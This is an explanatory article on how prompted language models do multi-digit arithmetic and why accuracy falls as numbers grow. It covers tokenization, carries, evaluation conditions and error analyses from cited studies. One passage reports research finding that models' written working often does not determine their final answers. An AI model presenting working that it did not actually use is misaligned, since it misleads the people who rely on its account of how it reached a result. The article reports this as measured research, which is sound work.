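# How Well Prompted Language Models Do Arithmetic, and Why They Fail on Larger Numbers

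## What a prompted language model is asked to do in arithmetic

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. It can do arithmetic even though the model itself has no built-in calculator. It is nearly always right with small numbers, but it makes more mistakes as the numbers get larger, and past some size it almost never gets the whole answer right.

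The size of number at which models start to make errors varies widely. In January 2026, Sato told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer (*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*). It multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. Nine months later, Mohsenvand (2026) gave newer models 20 problems at each size and let them work at length before answering (*Sketchpad*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got every product right up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and every sum up to 100 digits. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got only 9 out of 20 fifteen-digit products right.

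### Tokens, prompts and "without training"

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. According to Microsoft's *Core concepts of LLMs*, a token may be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, and many are pieces of words. A long number may be split into single digits or groups of up to three. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Further training, called fine-tuning, then makes it useful for answering questions.

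The model also replies by prediction. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (248,320 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Mohsenvand built on). It then adds one token, often the one with the highest score, to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. If each digit is a separate token, the model continues "28 × 43 =" with 1, then 2, then 0, then 4. It writes the leftmost digit first and doesn't change it afterward.

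A prompt is the text a user gives the model, usually instructions or some examples of the task done successfully, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. The standard terms for types of prompt come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and reported that it could do some three-digit arithmetic. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. A one-shot addition prompt can be as short as "359 + 276 = 635; 147 + 255 =". Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, whereas fine-tuning does, usually with thousands of examples or more.

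"Without training" means that the tester adds no training, though the model may already have practised arithmetic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a model whose training history is public, and notes that every stage of its fine-tuning included a significant amount of mathematics. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check this. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model with examples in its prompt learns the task from those examples or only recognises one from its training, and a test score alone does not answer that question.

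### Adding and multiplying by hand

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses 147 + 255 as its running example, which is a good one because there is a carry into every column after the first. In the rightmost column, 7 + 5 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the middle column, 4 + 5 plus the carry is 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the leftmost column, 1 + 2 plus the carry is 4, so the sum is 402.

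In general, number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i and cᵢ the carry that comes into it, with c₀ = 0. The digit to write and the carry to pass on are

sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the half-brackets round down.

In column addition, each column depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. Anyone who gets all 200 right and keeps the columns in order can add numbers of any length. Mohsenvand extends the table to 242 rows to allow for blank cells, and gives a computer-checked proof that a network which gets every row right, and receives only one column at a time, adds exactly at every length. That network was trained for the task, and ordinary code moved it from column to column. According to a companion result, when each step also has access to the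 earlier steps, as it does when a chat model writes out its working, no finite set of test problems can guarantee correct answers on untested ones. Any accuracy figure for a prompted model on long numbers is therefore an estimate from a sample.

Multiplication takes more work. To find 34 × 29, we first multiply 34 by 9. Since 4 × 9 is 36, we write 6 and carry 3. Then 3 × 9 is 27, and adding the carried 3 makes 30, so the first line is 306. Next, we multiply 34 by 2 to get 68 and move it one place to the left because the 2 stands for twenty, so the second line is 680. Adding the two lines gives 306 + 680 = 986.

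Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four single-digit products, some carrying and an addition at the end. For two n-digit numbers, multiplication takes n² single-digit products, while addition takes n column sums. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a set of algebra tests, uses multiplication for its number-size problems for this reason. Multiplication also produces larger carries. When two numbers are added, no carry exceeds 1, but in 99 × 99 the tens column adds 81 + 81 and a carry of 8 from the units to get 170, so 17 is carried to the next column (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, *Close enough?*, 2026).

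### The carry runs against the direction of writing

A person adding 147 and 255 on paper writes the 4 of 402 last. A language model writes it first, even though that digit depends on the units column. If 255 were 252, the sum would be 399, so changing the last digit of one operand can change every digit of the answer. A model that may give only the result can't write down the carry, so it must account for the carry in the computation that produces the first token. A model that writes 402 as one token has a similar problem, because it must get all three digits right at once.

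*Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how models handle numbers, points out that whether a column receives a carry can usually be determined from the column to its right. If that column's digits sum to 10 or more, it always sends a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, it never does. If they sum to 9, the carry depends on the next column to the right, or on one further along if that column also sums to 9. In the worst case, such as 44445 + 55556 = 100001, every column except the units sums to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units column. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 9, so three given adjacent columns all sum to 9 in about one in a thousand additions.

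An exact method can therefore write the leftmost digit first, provided it looks past any 9s before writing that digit. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) builds on GASING, a way of teaching arithmetic that starts from the largest place. Researchers who train their own models can also reverse the order of the answer's digits. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), models wrote the units digit first, so each new digit depended on only two operand digits and a carry. A prompted model writes in the usual order unless the prompt asks for something else.

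The first digit of a product is harder to determine, because every partial product can affect it. For example, 34 × 29 is 986, which has three digits, while 34 × 30 is 1020, which has four. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that Sato tested on every pair up to 99 × 99, answered 1006 for 34 × 29. A single slip in the school method would give the same answer: carrying 5 instead of 3 in 34 × 9 makes the first line 326 instead of 306. But the answer alone does not show that the model worked this way.

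### Recall, heuristics, or a procedure with slips

There are three broad accounts of what goes on between the prompt and the answer, and they predict different things as the operands grow.

A model can answer by **recall**, reproducing an answer that appeared with the problem in its training text. Accuracy should then depend on how often people write the problem down and hardly at all on its difficulty, so errors should appear in unexpected places. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller relative of the model above, got every product right with operands up to 20 and then answered 42 for 1 × 21. This mistake would be strange if the model multiplied digit by digit, but natural if it had memorized only some products. A model that relies on recall should give almost no exact answers for numbers larger than those in ordinary text.

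A model using heuristics applies rules that give the answer, or narrow it down, for only some inputs. Baeumel and colleagues propose that, in addition, the model looks only at the next column to predict a carry, and guesses if that column sums to 9. They calculate that this rule gets the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time. With no example in the prompt, they measured 97.1% for Gemma-7B and 94.6% for Mistral-7B, two open models. Their calculation assumes that all 19 possible column sums are equally common, but 9 is the most common, and with random digits the rule would be right about 95% of the time. That still roughly fits the measurements. Stronger evidence for the rule is that both models had trouble with the first digit precisely when the next column summed to 9.

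A rule like this does very well on short numbers and badly on long ones. In a ten-digit addition, the carry can be uncertain in every column except the units, which has nothing to its right. If the rule gets each of those nine columns right 95% of the time, it gets the whole sum right 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the time, and with fifty digits this falls to 8%.

If a model multiplies using heuristics, its answers should be close but wrong, with roughly the right size, perhaps a correct last digit, and errors in the middle digits. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models struggle notably with the middle digits and attributes this to superficial pattern-matching.

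A model that uses **a procedure with slips** follows a method that would work for numbers of any size but occasionally gets a step wrong. If each step fails independently with probability p, an answer that takes k steps is right with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If one single-digit product in a thousand is wrong and every addition is right, a two-digit multiplication, which needs four products, succeeds 99.6% of the time, and a twenty-digit one, which needs 400, succeeds 67%. Accuracy falls gradually as the numbers get longer, faster in multiplication than in addition, and does not depend on whether anyone has written the problem down before.

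GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 fits this account. The two partial products to add are 254 and 10,160. In the tens column, 5 + 6 makes 11, and forgetting to carry the 1 gives 10,314, which was the model's answer. But a model could also get 10,314 by estimating the size of the product well and working out the last two digits separately, so one such match is weak evidence.

The accuracy curve will not distinguish the last two accounts either. The lookahead rule gave 0.95 to a power that grows with the number of digits, and slips give 1 − p to a power that grows with the number of steps. For addition, both produce the same kind of curve. The accounts differ in which problems fail. Under the lookahead rule, errors start at columns next to a 9, while slips could occur anywhere. Real errors may well have features of both. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found many addition errors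 that behave like independent slips but occur at columns summing to 9 or 10.

More than one of these accounts can be true at once. A pupil who multiplies 34 by 29 on paper follows a procedure but also recalls that 4 × 9 = 36, so "recall" here means recalling the whole problem and its answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Dalton sees no consensus on how much models reason and how much they rely on memory and heuristics, and expects that they do both.

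### How many problems there are

Counting the possible problems can test the explanation that models recall their answers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs to multiply or add. Each extra digit in both operands multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so n-digit operands give 81 × 100ⁿ⁻¹ pairs.

| Digits in each operand | Ordered pairs | Single-digit products in one long multiplication |
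|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 4 |
| 3 | 810,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 million | 16 |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| 20 | 8.1 × 10³⁹ | 400 |

Treating 34 × 29 and 29 × 34 as one problem roughly halves the pairs, which changes nothing below.

A table of all two-digit products would fit in a slim book. Text from the web could easily contain most of it, and a model could store it, so a perfect score on two-digit products is compatible with all three accounts. The table is also small enough to test in full, as Bolton and colleagues did. For three-digit numbers, they had to use a random sample of 3,000 of the 810,000 pairs.

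It is unclear whether models answer three- and four-digit multiplication problems by recall. Writing out all 81 million multiplications of two four-digit numbers, one per line, would not produce much text by the standards of these models, so storage does not rule out recall. Recall is less likely because people rarely write down problems such as 4,817 × 2,936, though a developer could generate millions of them for training.

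A model could not store a table of all ten-digit products. With a trillion weights, it would have to keep 81 million answers in each weight. A training text of a hundred trillion tokens would cover only about one problem in 810,000, even if every token somehow held a complete multiplication. If a model gets randomly chosen ten-digit problems right, it has worked them out in some way. This is even clearer for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which all got 20 out of 20 on Mohsenvand's twenty-digit products, though they could write thousands of tokens of working before they answered.

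## Deciding whether the model may write out steps or use a calculator

The models Sato tested made mistakes on much smaller products than the ones Mohsenvand tested. Mohsenvand's models were newer, which accounts for some of the difference, but Sato also allowed models to reply only with the integer, whereas Mohsenvand let them work at length before answering. An evaluator has to choose between such conditions first and report the choice.

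### Four conditions

| Condition | What the model may do before it answers | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing: hidden reasoning is off and the reply holds only the result | How much arithmetic fits into the computation that produces the answer's own tokens |
| Written steps | Write visible working, by its own method or one in the prompt | How reliably the model carries out short steps and combines them |
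| Reasoning model with a token budget | Write long working, often hidden, up to a limit | The accuracy it reaches for that many tokens, including any checking it does |
| Tool use | Pass the calculation to a calculator or to program code | Whether it calls the tool, sends the right problem and copies the result |

Requiring a direct answer is best for studying recall and heuristics, because the model can't write out a method. If it may write out steps, it can solve a long problem by following a procedure that requires remembering only single-digit facts. With a tool, the model does almost none of the arithmetic itself. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its remaining errors came from not calling the tool or miscopying its result.

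Scores from different conditions are not comparable, even for one model. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 got 14.2% of 500 multiplication problems exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% of the same problems with high reasoning. A gap between two companies' models therefore means little if only one of them was reasoning.

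It is hard to stop a model from working through steps. Bie and colleagues told their models to write just the answer, but that instruction doesn't control any hidden reasoning before the visible reply. Kreitner and colleagues turned reasoning off or down in the models' settings and also told them not to show steps. Kimi K2, which has no reasoning mode, still averaged 13 tokens per division and 78 per multiplication, so it probably wrote out some of its working. The lowest setting in the study for Gemini 2.5 Pro still allowed 128 tokens of thinking.

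Testers also can't always tell whether a model used a tool. The prompt told the models, in capital letters, not to use calculators, Python or Wolfram Alpha, and the visible reasoning looked like hand calculation. But the researchers couldn't check what the closed models did behind the interface, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Testers can rule out hidden tool use by running an open model on their own machine.

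### Why written steps help

All of these models are transformers, which produce each token by running the text through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The stack has the same number of layers for a twenty-digit product as for 3 × 4, so a model that answers in one forward pass can't adapt the amount of computation to the problem, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out.

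A model that answers 34 × 29 directly must do all the computation needed for the 9 of 986 in its first pass. If it first writes "34 × 9 = 306" and "34 × 20 = 680", it can read those results from the text in later passes and only has to add them. Longer problems take more passes to write out, without adding much to the work of any one pass.

A direct answer also comes out in several tokens, but the early digits of a product probably don't serve as steps toward the later ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of transformer, that the number of written steps needed to find a single digit of a product of two N-digit numbers grows at least in proportion to N. Its argument that the answer's own digits can't replace those steps relies on a conjecture and on the observation that transformers do much worse at multiplication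 than at addition, even though both answers come out digit by digit.

Writing out enough steps removes the limit set by a fixed number of layers. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T logic gates if it writes T steps. The survey also lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed number of layers alone cannot do. That claim is too strong, because a wide enough circuit of fixed depth can add by working out all the carries in parallel. In practice, the models that Kreitner and colleagues tested with little or no reasoning got between 50% and 82% of their additions exactly right.

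These proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, and some of them apply to nothing that anyone will ever test. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* takes its motivation from a theorem that guarantees failure for a model with L layers when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens), d is the size of the vectors they handle, p is the numerical precision in bits, and n is the length of the input. With 32 heads, vectors of size 128 and 16-bit precision, the product Hdp is 65,536. Even with a single layer, the guarantee would then apply only to inputs of about 10⁷⁷ tokens or more.

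Experiments are better evidence for models of ordinary size. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open reasoning models on a different task, working out the combined effect of a long list of operations, like following a few cards through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, the models scored at the baseline. When the length of the written steps was limited, they helped less as the list grew.

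A limit on output tokens can also distort a test of how accuracy changes with operand size. Suppose a model needs ten tokens to write each single-digit product. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 49 products, or 490 tokens, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64, or 640 tokens, not counting the tokens needed to add the products. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy would collapse at eight digits because the model would run out of tokens, however well it could multiply.

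### Accuracy and token use in eight models

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 on nine tasks, with 500 problems per task. The numbers ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, had up to 15 significant digits, and included decimals and negatives. Since the number of digits varied, each percentage is an average over easy and hard problems. These are some of the exact-match results:

| Model and reasoning setting | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
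|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5, high | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 128-token budget | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32,768-token budget | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 72.2% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24,576-token budget | 84.0% | 27.8% | 31.6% | 13,698 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, off | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
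| DeepSeek v3.1, on | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 6,921 |
| GPT OSS 120B, high | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 1,820 |

With little or no reasoning, no model got more than 24% of the products or 22% of the quotients right. This fits the theory that a fixed stack of layers suits addition but not multiplication.

Kreitner and colleagues report that a single calculation takes between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 averaged 28,086 tokens on powers and roots. It used 8,749 tokens per multiplication, about 400 times as many as at the minimal setting. Each token requires a forward pass.

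Models that used more tokens did not reliably get more answers right. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 87.2% of the products right using 1,820 tokens for each, well below the researchers' range, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than seven times as many and got 27.8% right. A token budget shows how much a model may write but not how well it uses those tokens, so an evaluator should report both the budget and the number of tokens used.

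### The partial-credit score

Exact match treats an answer with one wrong digit like a wild guess. To separate the two, Kreitner and colleagues also report a score called log-sMAPE. For a right answer y and a model's answer ŷ, it starts from the relative error

sMAPE = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

log-sMAPE = min(1, −log₁₀(sMAPE) / 15)

A tiny constant keeps the logarithm defined when the error is zero, and an exact answer scores 1. The score is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that are right before the first error, so a score of 0.2 means the first three digits are right.

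For example, GPT-5.2 answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. The error is 100 and the two numbers sum to 20,728, so sMAPE is 0.0048 and the score is 0.15. The divisor is always 15, so near misses on short answers get little credit. Even 10,415, wrong only in its last digit, would score 0.29.

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning averaged 30.9% on multiplication. Exact answers contributed 14.2 points. The other 16.7 points came from the 85.8% of answers that were wrong, which therefore scored about 0.19 each on average, equivalent to three correct leading digits. This looks more like estimating the product's size than like long multiplication with one mistake, which would usually leave more of the leading digits correct. However, several mistakes in one answer could lower the score as much.

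Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. On addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial-credit score was 99.6% with the small thinking budget and 97.4% with the large one, but its exact-match accuracy was 82.2% with the small budget and 91.0% with the large one. With the small budget, its wrong answers matched the correct ones to nearly 15 digits on average, and some may be rounding mistakes rather than failed additions. Exact match is the better measure for anyone who needs the exact number, and the claim that models add well without reasoning is much safer if it refers to partial credit.

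### Algorithmic prompting

Before reasoning models, testers had to use the prompt to get a model to work carefully. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) describes the most thorough attempt, which used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and changed only the prompt.

Their addition prompt works through three examples: 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. It first writes each number as a list of digits and counts the digits. For the units of the first example, it computes 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, states that 15 is greater than 10, and takes the remainder 5 as the answer digit. It then calculates the carry as (15 − 5)/10 = 1. Before the next column, it copies out the digits still to be added, so that the model can always take the last digit of each list instead of finding one in the middle.

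This detail is meant to keep the model from learning the wrong rule. If an example shows only that 2 + 6 carries nothing and 8 + 7 carries 1, a model could learn that the second column always carries. Accuracy fell when the researchers left out the explicit carry calculation, and it was extremely low with a terser layout that showed only the running digits and carries.

The method worked on much longer sums than those in the examples, whose answers had at most five digits. At 19 digits, Codex got 90.5% right, compared with 9.5% when given plain solved examples. Beyond that length, the working began to exceed the model's 8,000-token limit. For products with seven-digit answers and at least one factor below 1,000, Codex got 79.7% right, compared with 5.5% when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step explanations.

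Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model was following the method or just copying its layout. When they put an error into every calculation step of the examples, accuracy dropped to almost zero, but errors in only a few steps had little effect. Whenever the final sum was right, every intermediate step was right too. This is good evidence that the model follows the method but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out.

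The model added the two digits and the carry correctly in every question. It made the most mistakes when copying the remaining digits of the second number, which it got wrong in 2.1% of questions. Most errors came early, when the lists were longest. The chance of an error therefore grew with the amount of text to copy, whereas the formula (1 − p)ᵏ assumes it is the same at every step.

Reasoning models now get better results than this technique did. GPT-5 with high reasoning got 98.4% of its additions and subtractions right with no worked example in the prompt, and Mohsenvand's best models handled sums far longer than 19 digits. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro made no multiplication mistakes in the paper's original tests, though it used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. Algorithmic prompting is still useful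 for models without a reasoning mode, and for testing whether a model can follow a method the tester has chosen.

### Written steps that are wrong or unused

When a model writes out its steps, a reader can find the one that failed. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three small open models do two-digit multiplications in a fixed layout, with both partial products, their sum and a final answer. For 62 × 79, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but then gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898. The addition involves no carry, and the error is in the tens column, where the model wrote 5 for 5 + 4.

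The partial products often did not add up to the stated answer. This happened in 18% of Qwen3-8B's replies, 30% of Gemma 2 9B's and 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The three models got 76%, 63% and 35% of the final answers right, respectively.

Coherent written steps can also mislead, because the model may not have used them to reach its answer. Hong and colleagues tested this by stopping a model partway, changing one partial product by between 1 and 9, and letting it continue. They counted the model as following its steps if the new total matched the changed number exactly. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict the outcome of this test. By the probe's predictions, Qwen3-8B wrote partial products that added up but did not determine its answer in 24% of cases. The figure was 40% for Qwen3-14B, which was larger and more accurate.

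The researchers call these cases direct recall, but the test doesn't show that the model remembered the whole product. The operands are still in the text, so the model could have worked out the total from them another way, such as with heuristics. A model that used the changed number but made an addition error would also count as not following its steps.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model depended on its written steps, while Hong and colleagues found that models often did not. The sizes of the problems may explain the difference. A model can produce a two-digit product without using its written steps, but it would struggle to produce a 19-digit sum that way. Neat steps on small numbers are therefore weak evidence that the model is following a procedure. An evaluator should score the final answer and check separately whether the steps lead to it. Where the software allows editing a half-finished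 reply, the evaluator should also change a step to see whether the answer changes with it.

### Settings to fix and publish

Two tests of the same model can give different results if any of these settings differ, so a published result should include all of them and the full prompt.

- The exact model version and the date of the test. "GPT-5" alone is not enough, since GPT-5.2 is a different model.
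- Whether hidden reasoning is on, at what level, and whether the model has access to tools. "Minimal" meant about 21 tokens per product for GPT-5 and about 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The token limit, and how many replies reached it. Hong and colleagues allowed 512 tokens for short working and 8,192 when they turned on a model's thinking mode for another task.
- Sampling. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token, and higher temperatures add randomness. Zhou and colleagues took one reply per problem at temperature 0. Hong and colleagues used 0.7 and averaged three runs, which also shows how much the score varies by chance.
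- The number of solved examples and their sizes. Hong and colleagues describe their prompts as zero-shot, but the multiplication prompt contains the full working for 39 × 44, which makes it one-shot in the usual sense. The same problem also appears among the questions whose answers they print, and a model could simply copy that one.
- Whether each prompt holds one problem or several. Bie and colleagues sent every addition separately. In a batch, earlier answers stay in the text and can act as examples, right or wrong, and all the problems share one token limit.
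- How the program extracts the answer. Bie and colleagues removed commas and took whichever string of digits was closest to the correct sum, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as right when the sum was 1234, while "1 234" with a space counted as wrong. In thinking mode, Hong and colleagues read only the text after the end of the reasoning and recorded unfinished reasoning as a format failure. Under the first rule, a correct number anywhere in the reply is enough, while under the second a model can work out the right answer and still get no credit because it ran out of tokens.

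## Testing addition as numbers get longer

Addition is the easiest operation to test at many sizes, because each extra digit adds just one column to the sum. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues at Google tested every length from 1 to 100 digits. At each length they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, for a total of 10,000 sums per model, and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

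The testers chose the length first and then drew numbers of that length. Picking numbers at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ would instead produce 100-digit numbers nine times out of ten and almost no short ones.

The models were GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 27B from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested a second time with code execution allowed. Scoring was lenient in that the correct sum could appear anywhere in the reply, but it could not be part of a longer number. If the sum was 1234, for example, 9991234000 was wrong.

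Without code, every model fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better than smaller ones. Accuracy sometimes rose as the numbers got longer. Some of these increases are noise, because with 100 problems per length, a model whose true accuracy is 90% will often score 87% or 93%. Others are real and come from the way the models group digits.

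When it could use code, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script and did much better, though it sometimes skipped the script or miscopied the result.

Bie and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings they used. This matters most for GPT-5, which added far more accurately with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning when Kreitner and colleagues tested it.

### Sums of up to 1,000 digits in late 2026

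The most recent size sweep is Mohsenvand's, from October 31, 2026, and its newest models are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including reasoning, and a reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong. The table shows how many of 20 sums each model got right, with the number of replies that ran out of tokens in brackets.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
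|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 (1) | 9 (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 (2) | 0 (15) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 (9) | 0 (18) | 0 (20) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 (2) | 12 (8) | 8 (10) | 1 (19) | 0 (20) |

The brackets show that gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B fail in different ways. gpt-oss-120b nearly always ran out of tokens, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it adds. Gemma 4 31B finished 18 of its 300-digit sums and got 12 of those wrong. For a 1,000-digit sum, the budget allows about 33 tokens per column, including those for the final answer. That is enough for a terse method, but not for the one in the prompt that Zhou and colleagues wrote for Codex, which copies out all the remaining digits before each column.

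GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made all their errors in replies that they finished well within the budget. Their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong digit looks like a single slip, while hundreds could come from dropping or repeating one digit partway through, which would shift all the later digits.

Twenty problems per length is a small sample. A model that gets only 86% of such sums right still has a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20, and GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score at 1,000 digits than at 300 is not evidence that it adds longer numbers better. Even so, the three newest models got every 100-digit sum right, while the models in *AI-rithmetic* were already making mistakes at 20 digits. The later models are better and were also allowed to reason at length, and these two tests don't show how much each factor contributed.

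### Misalignment, close carries and runaway answers

To add two long numbers on paper, we line up their units digits and then add column by column. Bie and colleagues checked whether wrong answers matched a mistake in either step.

In a misalignment error, the model lines up the operands in the wrong columns. For example, 4321 plus 1234 is 5555, but a model that places the second number one column too far to the right adds 43210 and 1234 and gets 44444. To find such errors, the researchers calculated the sums produced by shifting either operand in each problem by 1 to 10 places. If the first six digits of a wrong answer matched one of these sums, they counted the answer as misaligned.

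For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting one of the operands by one place gives either 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 or 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115. An answer that starts with 567900 or 179011 counts as misaligned. The researchers required only six matching digits because models tend to make further errors as they go on, which makes longer matches unlikely.

They also estimated how often a wrong answer would match by chance. There are at most 20 shifted sums and about a million ways for an answer to start, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. But real wrong answers are not random, and when the shift is six places or more, the shifted sum nearly always starts with the first six digits of one operand. An answer that copies the start of an operand and then goes wrong would therefore count as misaligned. The researchers excluded only answers that copied a whole operand.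 This probably affects few cases, since the best-matching shift was typically one place for the Gemini and Gemma models and most often three for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. The rule also misses most one-place shifts in numbers of up to four digits, because the shifted sum is too short.

Except in GPT-5, the shift nearly always went in the same direction, as if the first number were the longer one. The researchers suggest this happens because people usually write the longer number first.

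A close-carry error is a carry wrongly added when a column adds up to 9, or wrongly omitted when it adds up to 10. In 352 + 146 = 498, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 5 as the first digit. In 352 + 157 = 509, the tens column adds up to 10, and a model that omits the carry writes 4. The researchers compared each answer with the correct sum from left to right and looked only at the first wrong digit. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or one too low and that column added up to 10.

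These totals include any carry into the column. The middle column of 199 + 199 = 398 adds up to 19, so it is not a close carry even though the answer has a 9 there. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of wrong answers would fit the definition. When the researchers counted every combination of error size and column total, the two close-carry combinations were much more common than any other.

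The third kind of error, a runaway answer, is at least 50% longer than the correct sum. Some had thousands of digits.

Misalignments and close-carry errors together made up 92.4% of mistakes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% for GPT-4o, 62.9% for GPT-5, 60.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Of nearly 18,000 answers that fit at least one of the two definitions, only 543 fit both.

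These are shares of very different totals. GPT-5's most common shift occurred fewer than 100 times in 10,000 sums, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's occurred about 2,000 times. A model can therefore have a larger share of unexplained errors and still add more accurately.

A close-carry error usually leaves most of the answer right, while a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong. So at lengths from 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups, one close to the correct sum and one far from it. An evaluator can roughly estimate how common each error is by counting the digits that must change to correct each wrong answer.

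Misalignment errors are evidence against recall. The prompt didn't ask for the sum of 5555550 and 123456, so a model that writes the first six digits of that sum has most likely worked them out from the digits in the prompt. It can add the digits in a column but has paired the wrong ones. Close-carry errors are harder to interpret, because either a heuristic or a procedure carried out with mistakes could produce them.

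### How tokens group the digits

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how a model receives the digits of a number. GPT-3's tokenizer had a single token for some three-digit numbers but not for others. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into groups of three from the left. It turns 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, whereas people group the digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Other models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, use one token per digit.

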